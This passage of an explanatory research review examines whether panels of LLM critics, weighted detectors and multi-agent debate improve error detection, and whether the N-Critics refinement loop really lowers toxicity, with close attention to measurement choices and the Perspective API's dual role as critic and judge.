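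Separately, more accurate models made more similar errors. According to the Helm regression, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average should give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong, against 60% for two average models. Replacing a panel's weak critics with strong ones, the obvious way to improve it, therefore also makes the critics' remaining mistakes more alike.

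Kim and colleagues do not establish why different language models make similar mistakes. They point to research that found similar internal representations in different models, which could explain it. Another possible reason is that as models improve, they stop making careless and idiosyncratic errors, and the questions they still get wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key.

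They also had one model grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. A critic that did the same would miss those errors.

Newer models show the same pattern as the older ones in that work, even when their designs differ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three recent language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Part of this agreement may come from applying a similar standard rather than missing the same things, since Jev and all three language models scored more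 severely than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded scales. Either way, passing uncertain cases from one judge to another beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the most favourable thresholds.

How much would it help to find critics that differ more? Rearranging the definition of φ gives the rate at which two critics miss the same fault:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

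*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. The study used simple classifiers called probes to read many of the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

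Under the formula, making each critic somewhat better can reduce shared misses more than making the critics somewhat more different. Suppose two critics each miss 30% of faults, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.36. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces the share of faults that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Leaving φ at 0.36 and lowering each critic's miss rate to 25% reduces it to 13.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they must share an error. The check can't detect the worse case, in which both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one.

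### Giving better critics more weight

Perhaps panels disappoint because weak critics have as much say as strong ones. Recent work on hallucination detectors gives this objection some support. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had four critics mark the erroneous passages in solutions to maths problems. They combined the marks either by plain averaging or with a learned weight for each critic:

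score for a token = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄, with the weights adding up to 1

Each a is the share of a critic's readings in which it marked the token as wrong. The researchers chose the weights that came closest to reference labels on a small set of examples, then measured the F1 between the tokens marked by the panel and those marked in the reference.

With plain averaging, more critics made the result worse. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored 70.0. Adding QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, lowered the score to 66.8, and then adding a small model with eight billion parameters lowered it to 60.2. Averaging probably gives too little weight to faults that only the strongest critics detect. Learned weights raised all three scores to between 78 and 79, so two weighted critics did about as well as four.

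This doesn't contradict Kohli, who found no gain from weighting the judges' votes. The nine judges had similar error rates on MNLI, from 28% to 36%, so there were few weak votes to discount. The four maths critics scored from 44 to 71 on one of the benchmarks, so there was much more to gain from distinguishing the strong critics from the weak ones.

The method needs reference labels, which a user asking an arbitrary question doesn't have. Min and colleagues took theirs from GPT-5 and o3, which come from the same company as the two strongest critics, so the scores may reward some mistakes that the labels and critics share. However, human raters scored the quality of the maths annotations at 4.63 out of 5. Errors in a chain of reasoning also differ from factual errors such as a wrong birthday, so good weights for one may be poor weights for the other.

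Combining detectors that check text against images also brings limited gains. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), averaging two detectors of similar strength improved the detection of false image captions in most cases, often by two to four points, but helped little on captions written by Gemini 3, whose errors were the hardest to find. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) selects from 40 candidate detectors, repeatedly adding the one that most improves the combination until it has ten or no remaining candidate helps.

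A critic can often disagree with another and still add little when the two are combined. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small detector and a large judge disagreed on about 30% of tokens, yet combining them brought essentially no gain on the validation data, where the large judge scored no better than a detector that flagged nothing.

### When critics read and answer one another

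In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. After a few rounds, the program usually takes a majority vote on the final answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported that debate was more accurate than a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

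A debate among three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra computation. The simplest control is to draw several answers from the same model and take a vote, without any discussion. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that the early debate experiments did not control for equal computation. In its own tests, debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

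Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and took a vote before any discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also needed fewer model calls than the debate. Debate scored higher than the vote on some individual tasks, including professional medicine.

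Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that a model's belief consists of ten notional votes, six of them for the correct answer. It then reads the answers of four other models, each with a 60% chance of being correct, and adds them to its tally. On average it gains 2.4 correct votes out of 4, so its belief becomes

(6 + 2.4) / (10 + 4) = 0.6

which is where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Any one debate may move a model towards the truth or away from it, but under these assumptions the average stays put.

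The proof treats each answer as a vote and ignores the quality of the argument behind it. If correct arguments were more persuasive than false ones, the average would rise. To show the potential gain, Choi and colleagues froze each model's answer as soon as it was right, which raised average accuracy to about 83% but requires knowing the correct answers in advance. When they instead had the models keep or adopt majority answers, debate improved but was still slightly less accurate than a plain vote.

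In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models. Each debate had three agents and three rounds, and the control took a vote over nine separate answers, so both methods generated the same number of answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine answers, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
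| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were correct) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single answer on most tasks but never clearly beat the control, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models had to reread the discussion. On the biographies, the task most relevant to factual hallucination, debate gained only one point. The gap to the control is harder to interpret there because free text has no single answer to vote on.

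Debate among different models also fell short of voting, with eighty mixed teams scoring about one point lower than votes over answers from the same models. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates had silently overflowed the models' context windows, the limits on how much text a model can take in. Correcting this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting into a tie, so some earlier comparisons may have understated how well debate performs.

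Discussion can make answers worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with copies of a model that revised their answers in isolation. Debate was no more accurate and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst configurations, models adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time and abandoned up to 70% of their correct answers because of others' comments.

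Debate does sometimes beat voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer unstated properties of products from pictures and text. With ten calls each, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and voting 86.7%, while a single answer reached 85.7%. Debate may have helped because the models could check arguments against the picture. Two agents debating for five rounds did best, and splitting the same number of calls among more agents lowered accuracy. Most of the tests in which debate failed used small open models, and stronger models may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

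Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how discussion affects the independence of models' answers. Three copies of a model debated, while another three reconsidered their answers separately for the same number of rounds. Debate beat an initial vote by about one percentage point with two of the three models tested. With the third, the gain was about half a point and uncertain. Compared with separate reflection, debate also raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points.

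After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had initially disagreed on, three copies of a model were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reflected alone. When Batra and colleagues forced each model to answer right after reading the others' messages, before any reasoning, about half to two-thirds of the eventual changes of answer had already happened. A loop like N-Critics, where each critic judges the draft without seeing the other critiques, at least avoids this loss of independence.

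## Does the loop lower toxicity?

In the N-Critics experiment, the average toxicity score of WizardLM-13b's text fell by about two-thirds, from 0.213 to 0.068. The drop is too large to be due to sampling chance. It is much harder to tell whether the critics caused it, because every rewriting prompt also contained an instruction to write something safer. Later experiments showed that such an instruction can greatly lower toxicity without any critics.

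### Half-sentences from the web

Mousavi and colleagues drew 1,700 prompts at random from the non-toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each sentence's toxicity with Perspective and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because toxic sentences are rare online and a random sample would contain few. They then split every sentence in two and scored the halves separately. The first half became the prompt, which counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. This gives 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

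The label "non-toxic" applies only to the opening of a sentence, which serves as the prompt. Half of the full sentences scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but fewer than a quarter of the openings did, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must come from toxic sentences. Mousavi and colleagues' example, a complaint about automated voices that "don't give a", shows how a clean opening can lead to a swear word. Gehman and colleagues found that the harmless-looking prompts that drew toxic text from every model they tested often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase. GPT-3, the largest of their models, wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for half of the non-toxic prompts.

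### A fall of two-thirds

WizardLM-13b wrote the continuations, and Koala-13b, Vicuna-13b, WizardLM-13b itself and Perspective critiqued them. Mousavi and colleagues then averaged the toxicity scores of the final texts. They give no margin of error, but with 1,700 scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average of 0.213 cannot exceed 0.01. The fall of 0.145 is many times larger than that.

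Diversity did not suffer. It rose from 0.937 to 0.944 on one measure and from 0.892 to 0.922 on another. Both measure the share of short word sequences in the output that are distinct. "The end the end the end", for example, contains five pairs of neighbouring words but only two different ones, so its score for pairs is 0.4. (Mousavi and colleagues describe their measures as covering pairs and triples of words, although their table labels them Dist1 and Dist2.)

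Such a score would reveal a generator that avoids offence by repeating one safe phrase, but not one that writes varied, polite and irrelevant continuations. Mousavi and colleagues do not report measures of fluency, of whether a rewrite still fits the opening, or of whether it keeps the first draft's meaning. In their customer-service example, a complaint is rewritten as apparent praise, and the result counts as a full success.

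Mousavi and colleagues also state that the improvement levels off beyond four critics, perhaps because the generator has reached the limit of its ability to write non-toxic text. However, their plot covers only zero to four critics. A slowdown within that range could have several causes besides overlap between the critics' errors. For instance, once most texts have met the 0.10 limit, another critic has little left to change. They also don't explain whether "zero critics" means the untouched first draft or a rewrite without critiques. Only the latter would test what the critics contribute.

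### A mean beside a maximum

Mousavi and colleagues list 0.068 for N-Critics in a table with 0.173 for CRITIC, 0.325 for ChatGPT and a range of figures for methods that train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They conclude that N-Critics outperforms ChatGPT and methods that require training. But they copied the other figures from earlier work, and those figures don't measure the same thing as the 0.068.

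Gou and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 non-toxic prompts, kept the highest toxicity score in each set of 25 and averaged those maximums. Gehman and colleagues had introduced this measure as expected maximum toxicity, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, a web page about the dataset, describes it as a "worst-case scenario". If s is the toxicity score and there are N prompts, the two measures are

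mean toxicity = (1/N) × Σ s(yᵢ)

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σ max(s(yᵢ,₁), s(yᵢ,₂), …, s(yᵢ,₂₅))

where yᵢ is the final text for prompt i and yᵢ,₁ to yᵢ,₂₅ are 25 separate continuations of it. The maximum also grows with the number of draws, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. GPT-2 without any prompt has an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, though nothing about the model has changed. The chance of seeing a toxic text grows in the same way. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a 48% chance of producing at least one text above 0.5 in 25 attempts. When *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) counted GPT-2's texts one by one, only 4.2% were above that line.

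Two other papers report both measures for the same model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) tested models in several languages, and the figures below cover German, English, Spanish and French. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) used a different prompt set, AttaQ, and sampled only three texts per prompt at a very low temperature, so the three were probably very similar.

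| Model | Work | Mean toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | *PolygloToxicityPrompts* | 0.271 | 0.485 |
| Llama-2-13b | *PolygloToxicityPrompts* | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | *PolygloToxicityPrompts* | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | *Test-Time Detoxification* | 0.166 | 0.222 |

For the three Llama-2 models, the maximum toxicity is 1.7 to 1.8 times the mean. At a ratio of 1.7, ChatGPT's maximum of 0.325 would correspond to a mean of about 0.19, and CRITIC's maximum of 0.173 to a mean of about 0.10. This conversion is rough because the ratio depends on the model and the number of draws, but it would remove about two-thirds of the apparent gap between CRITIC and N-Critics. The rest could easily come from the different generators.

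Before any refinement, WizardLM-13b has a lower toxicity figure (0.213) than ChatGPT (0.325), and slightly lower than a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reduce its Perspective score (0.218). It is hard to believe that an unrefined open model was that much less toxic than ChatGPT, and the change of measure explains most of the difference. The only valid comparison in the table is between WizardLM-13b's texts before and after refinement, because it uses the same generator and the same measure.

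### What else could lower the score

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the critics' effect, because a generator could follow the prompt's instruction to write a "healthier, safer" continuation without using any of the critiques.

The stopping rule can also lower the average. Suppose that 60% of a model's drafts score 0.05 and 40% score 0.45, for an average of 0.21. A program throws away any draft above 0.10 and draws another from the original prompt, up to four times. It returns a high-scoring text only if five drafts in a row fail:

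chance of failure = 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

new average ≈ 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.45 ≈ 0.054

In this invented example, redrawing alone cuts the average by about three-quarters, with no critique and no request for safer text. Some real prompts lead to toxic text almost every time, and redrawing would do little for them. But a loop that keeps trying until Perspective's score is low will usually end with a low score, regardless of what the critics contribute.

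### Taking away the scorer

Gou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the critique's source. They ran CRITIC's toxicity loop on ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, once with Perspective's scores and once with each model scoring its own text.

| Generator | Critique | Expected maximum toxicity | Chance of a text above 0.5 in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
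| ChatGPT | None (first draft) | 0.325 | 19.2% | 14.54 |
| ChatGPT | Perspective | 0.173 | 4.0% | 15.66 |
| ChatGPT | Its own scores | 0.339 | 22.3% | 17.33 |
| text-davinci-003 | None (first draft) | 0.344 | 21.0% | 13.97 |
| text-davinci-003 | Perspective | 0.180 | 4.5% | 14.43 |
| text-davinci-003 | Its own scores | 0.353 | 22.7% | 15.16 |

Expected maximum toxicity fell by almost half when the generators used Perspective's scores, but both ended slightly worse than they had started when they used their own. Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from outside the model is vital for this task. If that holds for N-Critics too, Perspective probably accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity, and the three chatbots for little of it.

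Replacing Perspective, however, may change two things at once, because its score goes into the rewriting prompt and also stops the loop when it falls below 10%. If the model's own score took over both roles, a generator that wrongly rated an insulting draft at 5% would never have been asked to revise it. The experiment would then show that these models were poor at deciding which drafts needed work, but not that they were unable to improve a draft on request.

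### A bare request to revise

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested repeated revision requests without a critic to comment on the text and without using a score to decide whether to stop. In the August 2026 version, six models with between about 2.6 and 7 billion parameters complete 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers then send each model a fixed instruction to revise its completion so that it is "clear, respectful, and non-toxic", with no hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, and repeat the instruction four times. Two open classifiers, neither of them Perspective, score the results afterwards.

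| Model | Toxicity, first draft | After one rewrite | After four rewrites | Perplexity, first draft | Perplexity, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 15.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 16.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 18.4 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| Zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 22.1 | 18.1 |
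| Zephyr-7b-beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

Toxicity fell in all six models, and the first rewrite accounted for 83% to 94% of the total fall. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 0.573 to 0.191 after one round and to 0.154 after four. A shorter instruction, without the sentence about hate speech, worked as well for this model (0.151 after four rounds) but less well for Qwen2.5-3B (0.304, against 0.218 with the full instruction). Redrawing can't explain the results, because every draft gets a rewrite and the average includes every rewrite, so fresh draws from the original prompt would leave the expected average unchanged.

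The perplexity figures are harder to interpret. Perplexity measures how surprising a second model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

where n is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the second model gives to token i after the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 for this. Perplexity rose in four of the six models, more than doubling in two of them, and fell in the two Zephyr models. At the same time, fluency ratings from Llama-3.1-8B barely moved. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learned from web text, where an abusive opening usually has an abusive ending, so a courteous ending surprises it however well it reads.

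Neither measure tests meaning. In the example that Lee and colleagues print, the user's opening describes a narrator who punched and "mule kicked" someone with "child-sized temples". The first draft describes the attack as horrifying and leaves the victims sobbing on the pavement. In the revision, the narrator still throws the punch, but the victims do the kicking, in panic, as they try to regain their balance. The toxicity score falls from 0.9751 to 0.0013. The revision also omits "mule kicked", which was part of the opening. If the classifiers scored whole completions like this one, some of the fall came from deleting the user's toxic words rather than from writing a cleaner continuation. The N-Critics prompt rules this out by telling the generator not to repeat the opening.

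### Why the two results disagree

The models that Gou and colleagues tested did not improve without an outside score, while those that Lee and colleagues tested improved a great deal. The experiments differ in at least four ways, and nobody has tested those differences one at a time.

The studies differ most visibly in their starting texts. Gou and colleagues used non-toxic openings, so many first drafts were probably already harmless and rewriting could remove little toxicity. Lee and colleagues chose toxic openings, which left far more room to improve.

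The models may also differ in how well they recognise toxic text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) asked a range of models to label 10,000 sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech and harmless sentences about the same groups. Llama-2-7b-chat, from 2023, wrongly labelled 46.4% of the harmless sentences as toxic. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 3.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so for 1.1% and missed none of the toxic sentences. Newer models may therefore be much better critics of their own text than ChatGPT was in early 2023, although some may have been trained on ToxiGen, which has been public since 2022. Age cannot fully explain the differences between models, because the two Zephyr models are also from 2023 and responded well to the instruction.

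The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a generator writes 25 continuations, of which one scores 0.34 and the other 24 score 0.20. It misjudges the worst one and leaves it unchanged, but rewrites the others, lowering their scores to 0.05. The mean, which Lee and colleagues use, falls from 0.21 to 0.06, but the maximum, which Gou and colleagues use, stays at 0.34.

The most important difference is probably who decides when to rewrite. Lee and colleagues have every draft rewritten, whereas the generator in Gou and colleagues' experiment could apparently choose not to rewrite. Perplexity rose more with the models' own scores than with Perspective's, so the models did rewrite some texts, perhaps the wrong ones. The two findings are compatible, because a model may judge poorly which drafts are toxic and still be able to clean up any draft it receives. For N-Critics, Perspective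 would then matter mainly for selecting which drafts to rewrite, and the instruction alone would be enough for most of the rewriting. This is a conjecture, but it fits both sets of results better than the view that critiques are essential.

### What the instruction changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes text. They measured how the average activation changes from the first draft to the revision:

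shift = average activation over the revision − average activation over the first draft

They compared this shift with a steering vector, which they calculated from other texts:

steering vector = average activation over non-toxic texts − average activation over toxic texts

The instruction tended to shift the model's internal state in the same direction as the steering vector, towards the state in which it processes inoffensive text. The match was far closer than for a random direction, and it persisted when the steering vector came from a different collection of comments. A neutral instruction to make the text more concise produced a weaker match.

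A match could still be a by-product, since polite text may produce "polite" activations whatever made the text polite. So the researchers averaged the shift over 200 separate prompts and added it to the activations of models that had not been asked to revise. This lowered toxicity more than the written instruction did in all six models. The comparison somewhat favours the injected shift, because the researchers tried several layers and strengths and plotted the best result for each model. The experiment is still good evidence that moving the activations in this direction is enough to lower toxicity.

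If this explanation is right, the generator doesn't need to find the offending word. The instruction changes the register of the whole output, which makes the offending word less likely, along with many harmless ones. This would explain why critiques such as "57% toxicity of PROFANITY", which don't identify specific words, could accompany a good rewrite. It would also explain why rewrites depart from the original meaning.

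*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, by Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), follows a single model over more rounds. The researchers had Zephyr-7b-sft-full complete openings from RealToxicityPrompts and told it from the start to use non-toxic content. In each later round, they told it to evaluate its last completion and write a less toxic one. Toxicity fell and then settled, on average within six rounds. Over the rounds, the model's activations moved towards a non-toxic direction, and its possible answers became more alike in meaning. A simple classifier given the change in activations between two rounds correctly predicted in 83% of cases whether the answers would become more or less varied in meaning.

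They describe the move towards the non-toxic state as irreversible, but their own test limits that claim. When they inserted a request for toxic text in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately shifted towards toxicity, despite the earlier polite instructions. The non-toxic state therefore lasts only while the instructions stay polite. Similarly, in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, an instruction to be offensive raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on non-toxic openings from 0.017 to 0.778 in one round.

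Toxicity also levels off when a single model refines its output with a fixed instruction and no other critics. The flattening curve in the N-Critics plot is therefore weak evidence about the right number of critics, since the generator might have settled at the same level with one critic or none.

### Pointing to the harmful words

A critique could still help if it gave the generator specific information. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which a single model writes, judges and rewrites text, so the refinement loop runs during the writing instead of after it. The model first reads its own earlier outputs and lists the words that tend to signal toxicity, such as "lazy", "stupid" and even "not". When one of these words appears in a new text, the model judges whether the text so far is toxic and, if so, rewrites it before continuing.

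Essentially none of the rewrites from 3,000 ToxiGen prompts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Zhang and colleagues also told the same models to reason step by step about how to respond safely and then reply, without the word list or the repeated checks. Between 0.07% and 1.25% of those replies scored above 0.5, depending on the model. On a separate set of ToxiGen prompts, 34% to 40% of the same models' outputs exceeded 0.5 without either method. The loop left fewer toxic outputs than the step-by-step instruction, but the instruction alone removed nearly all of them.

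The system is meant to produce training data. Zhang and colleagues paired each toxic text with its rewrite and trained models to prefer the rewrite. After training, the share of toxic outputs fell from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no loop at answering time. The trained models' outputs were still much more toxic than the rewrites used to train them, so the loop gave the better result here, though it needs extra model calls on every request.

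The loop's rewrites change the meaning of the text more than the small human edits in the ParaDetox dataset do. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the rewrites scored 0.785 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.933 for ParaDetox. The rewriting prompt partly explains this, because it asks for "positive and inclusive language" and gives examples. One example turns a sentence calling students lazy and unwilling to work into one saying that they may benefit from more motivation and support. A model that imitates this example will lower toxicity by changing what the text claims.

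Park and colleagues' AEGIS system marks the harmful words for the generator. They compared rewriting with and without those marks, and the results depended on the judge.

| Rewriting | Toxicity score | Similarity to the original (BERTScore) | Meaning kept, rated 1–5 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Toxicity removed, rated 1–5 by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marked words | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
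| With marked words | 0.35 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| With marked words and up to three rounds of reflection | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

Judged by the toxicity score, unguided rewriting fails badly and the marks make the system work. In Gemini's ratings, however, unguided rewriting removes most of the offence, slightly more than guided rewriting does, and its main fault is destroying the meaning. The toxicity score comes partly from the detector that supplied the marks, so it may favour texts rewritten to follow them. In both sets of ratings, marking the words helps to preserve meaning. This is a plausible benefit of a good critique, since a generator told which words are at fault can leave the others alone. The N-Critics experiment did not measure meaning, so it could not have detected this benefit.

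In AEGIS, further rounds of refinement could lower toxicity, especially in Korean and Chinese, but the output sometimes became less similar to the original. Park and colleagues call their work exploratory. They chose small generators because stronger ones might rewrite well without any marks.

### The missing control

None of these experiments tests the N-Critics loop without its critiques while keeping everything else the same. In the nearest precedent, a control in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues left out the critique and found that large models revised their harmful replies about equally well. Lee and colleagues use no critics, and they use their neutral instruction only to study activations, so they don't report how much toxicity falls when a model merely shortens its text.

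A full test would give the same generator the same 1,700 prompts under five conditions and add one ingredient at a time.

| Condition | Asks for safer text | Critiques in the prompt | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | No | None | – |
| New drafts until one scores below 0.10 | No | None | The stopping rule |
| Rewrites until one scores below 0.10 | Yes | None | The instruction and the sight of the last draft |
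| The same, with Perspective's critique | Yes | Perspective | The scorer's comments |
| The same, with all four critics | Yes | Perspective and three chatbots | The chatbots' comments |

Mousavi and colleagues report the first and last rows, 0.213 and 0.068. The third row is the most important control. If its score were near 0.07, the critiques would be adding almost nothing to the reduction in toxicity, and the program could drop 12 of its 21 calls, all to language models, and leave Perspective's comments out of the prompt. A score near 0.15 would be strong evidence that the critiques help. Each row would also need a measure of how well the output keeps the original meaning, because a generator can reach a low score by replacing every complaint with a compliment.

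The loop's effect on toxicity may differ for newer generators. Llama-2-7b-chat had a mean toxicity score of 0.093 on its test, down from 0.271 before chat training. That average is below the 0.10 threshold at which the N-Critics loop stops, so a model like this would often return its first draft unchanged on ordinary prompts.

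## When the toxicity scorer is both critic and judge

N-Critics uses Perspective both to reduce toxicity and to measure the reduction. Perspective's scores go into the rewriting prompt, a low toxicity score ends the loop, and the results include a toxicity score for the final texts. Perspective's mistakes can therefore count as successes. If it gives a veiled insult a low score, the loop returns the insult and the text counts as clean in the results.

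### One scorer, several roles

Gou and colleagues state openly that in CRITIC, Perspective supplies the critique, stops the loop and grades the final texts, except in the runs where the models scored their own drafts. Some of the rival methods they tested also relied on Perspective. The reinforcement learning methods PPO and Quark used its score as their reward, and Self-Correct used it to build training examples.

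The N-Critics paper is less explicit. Mousavi and colleagues write that they assessed toxicity with Perspective "in conjunction with" three chatbots, but don't say which of these produced the reported average. Perspective is the most likely source, but the chatbots were critics too, so the scorer was also a critic either way. The prompts also came from a set that Perspective had sorted into toxic and non-toxic.

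Mousavi and colleagues also state that N-Critics does not rely on proprietary models and tools, such as GPT and Google search. However, Perspective is a proprietary service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It is free to use, but outsiders cannot inspect the model or keep a copy of it.

### How a noisy score flatters the loop

To estimate the size of the problem, suppose half of a generator's drafts have a true toxicity of 0.05 and half have 0.40, where true toxicity is the share of readers who would find the text toxic. The scorer returns the correct figure for 80% of drafts of each kind and the other kind's figure for the remaining 20%. The program accepts any draft that scores below 0.10 and otherwise draws a new one, up to four times. The generator gets no critique, so new drafts are no better on average than the first.

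Half of all drafts pass. Of those, 80% have a true toxicity of 0.05 and 20% have a true toxicity of 0.40, for an average of 0.12. In one case out of 32, all five drafts fail and the program returns the last one, whose true toxicity averages 0.33 in such cases.

final score = 31/32 × 0.05 + 1/32 × 0.40 ≈ 0.061

final true toxicity = 31/32 × 0.12 + 1/32 × 0.33 ≈ 0.127

| | First drafts | Returned texts |
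|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.225 | 0.061 |
| Average true toxicity | 0.225 | 0.127 |
| Texts with a true toxicity of 0.40 | 50% | 22% |
| Texts with a true toxicity of 0.40 that the scorer passes | 10% | 19% |

The score falls by 73% but true toxicity falls by only 44%, so the score overstates the improvement. The share of toxic texts that the scorer misses almost doubles. A perfect scorer would also end at 0.061, so the final score doesn't show how many mistakes the scorer made.

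Human ratings of real text also suggest that lowering the score does reduce toxicity, but imperfectly. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering it during generation. People judged the results less toxic on average, broadly in line with Perspective's scores. After strong detoxification, however, they considered most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 harmless, so a loop that keeps rewriting such texts has little toxicity left to remove.

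### What the score means, and how it changed

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models and 29 use it to filter training data. The survey also finds that Perspective's public definition of toxicity doesn't match its training labels. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions for annotators required only one of the two.

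The score is also hard to interpret as a probability. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Even if a score is exactly right for such a set, it needs adjusting for a collection in which a share p of texts is toxic:

adjusted odds = score / (1 − score) × p / (1 − p)

When p is 5%, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a 5% chance that the text is toxic, and a score of 0.10 to about a 0.6% chance. The 10% limit in CRITIC and N-Critics is therefore a cutoff on the score, not a 10% risk of toxicity.

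Perspective scores a text without information about its author, its audience or the message it replies to. It can therefore flag a reply that condemns hate speech and miss hostility that depends on background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues also cite evidence that it processed only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit the documentation did not mention. In a loop that refines long answers, abuse after that point would neither trigger a rewrite nor affect the grade.

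Jigsaw retrained the model behind its Perspective API from time to time, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In February 2023, 11,676 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts counted as toxic, down from the published 21,744. The paper also rescored the texts behind HELM, a public benchmark of 37 language models, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place for its share of toxic outputs. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published months earlier, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text.

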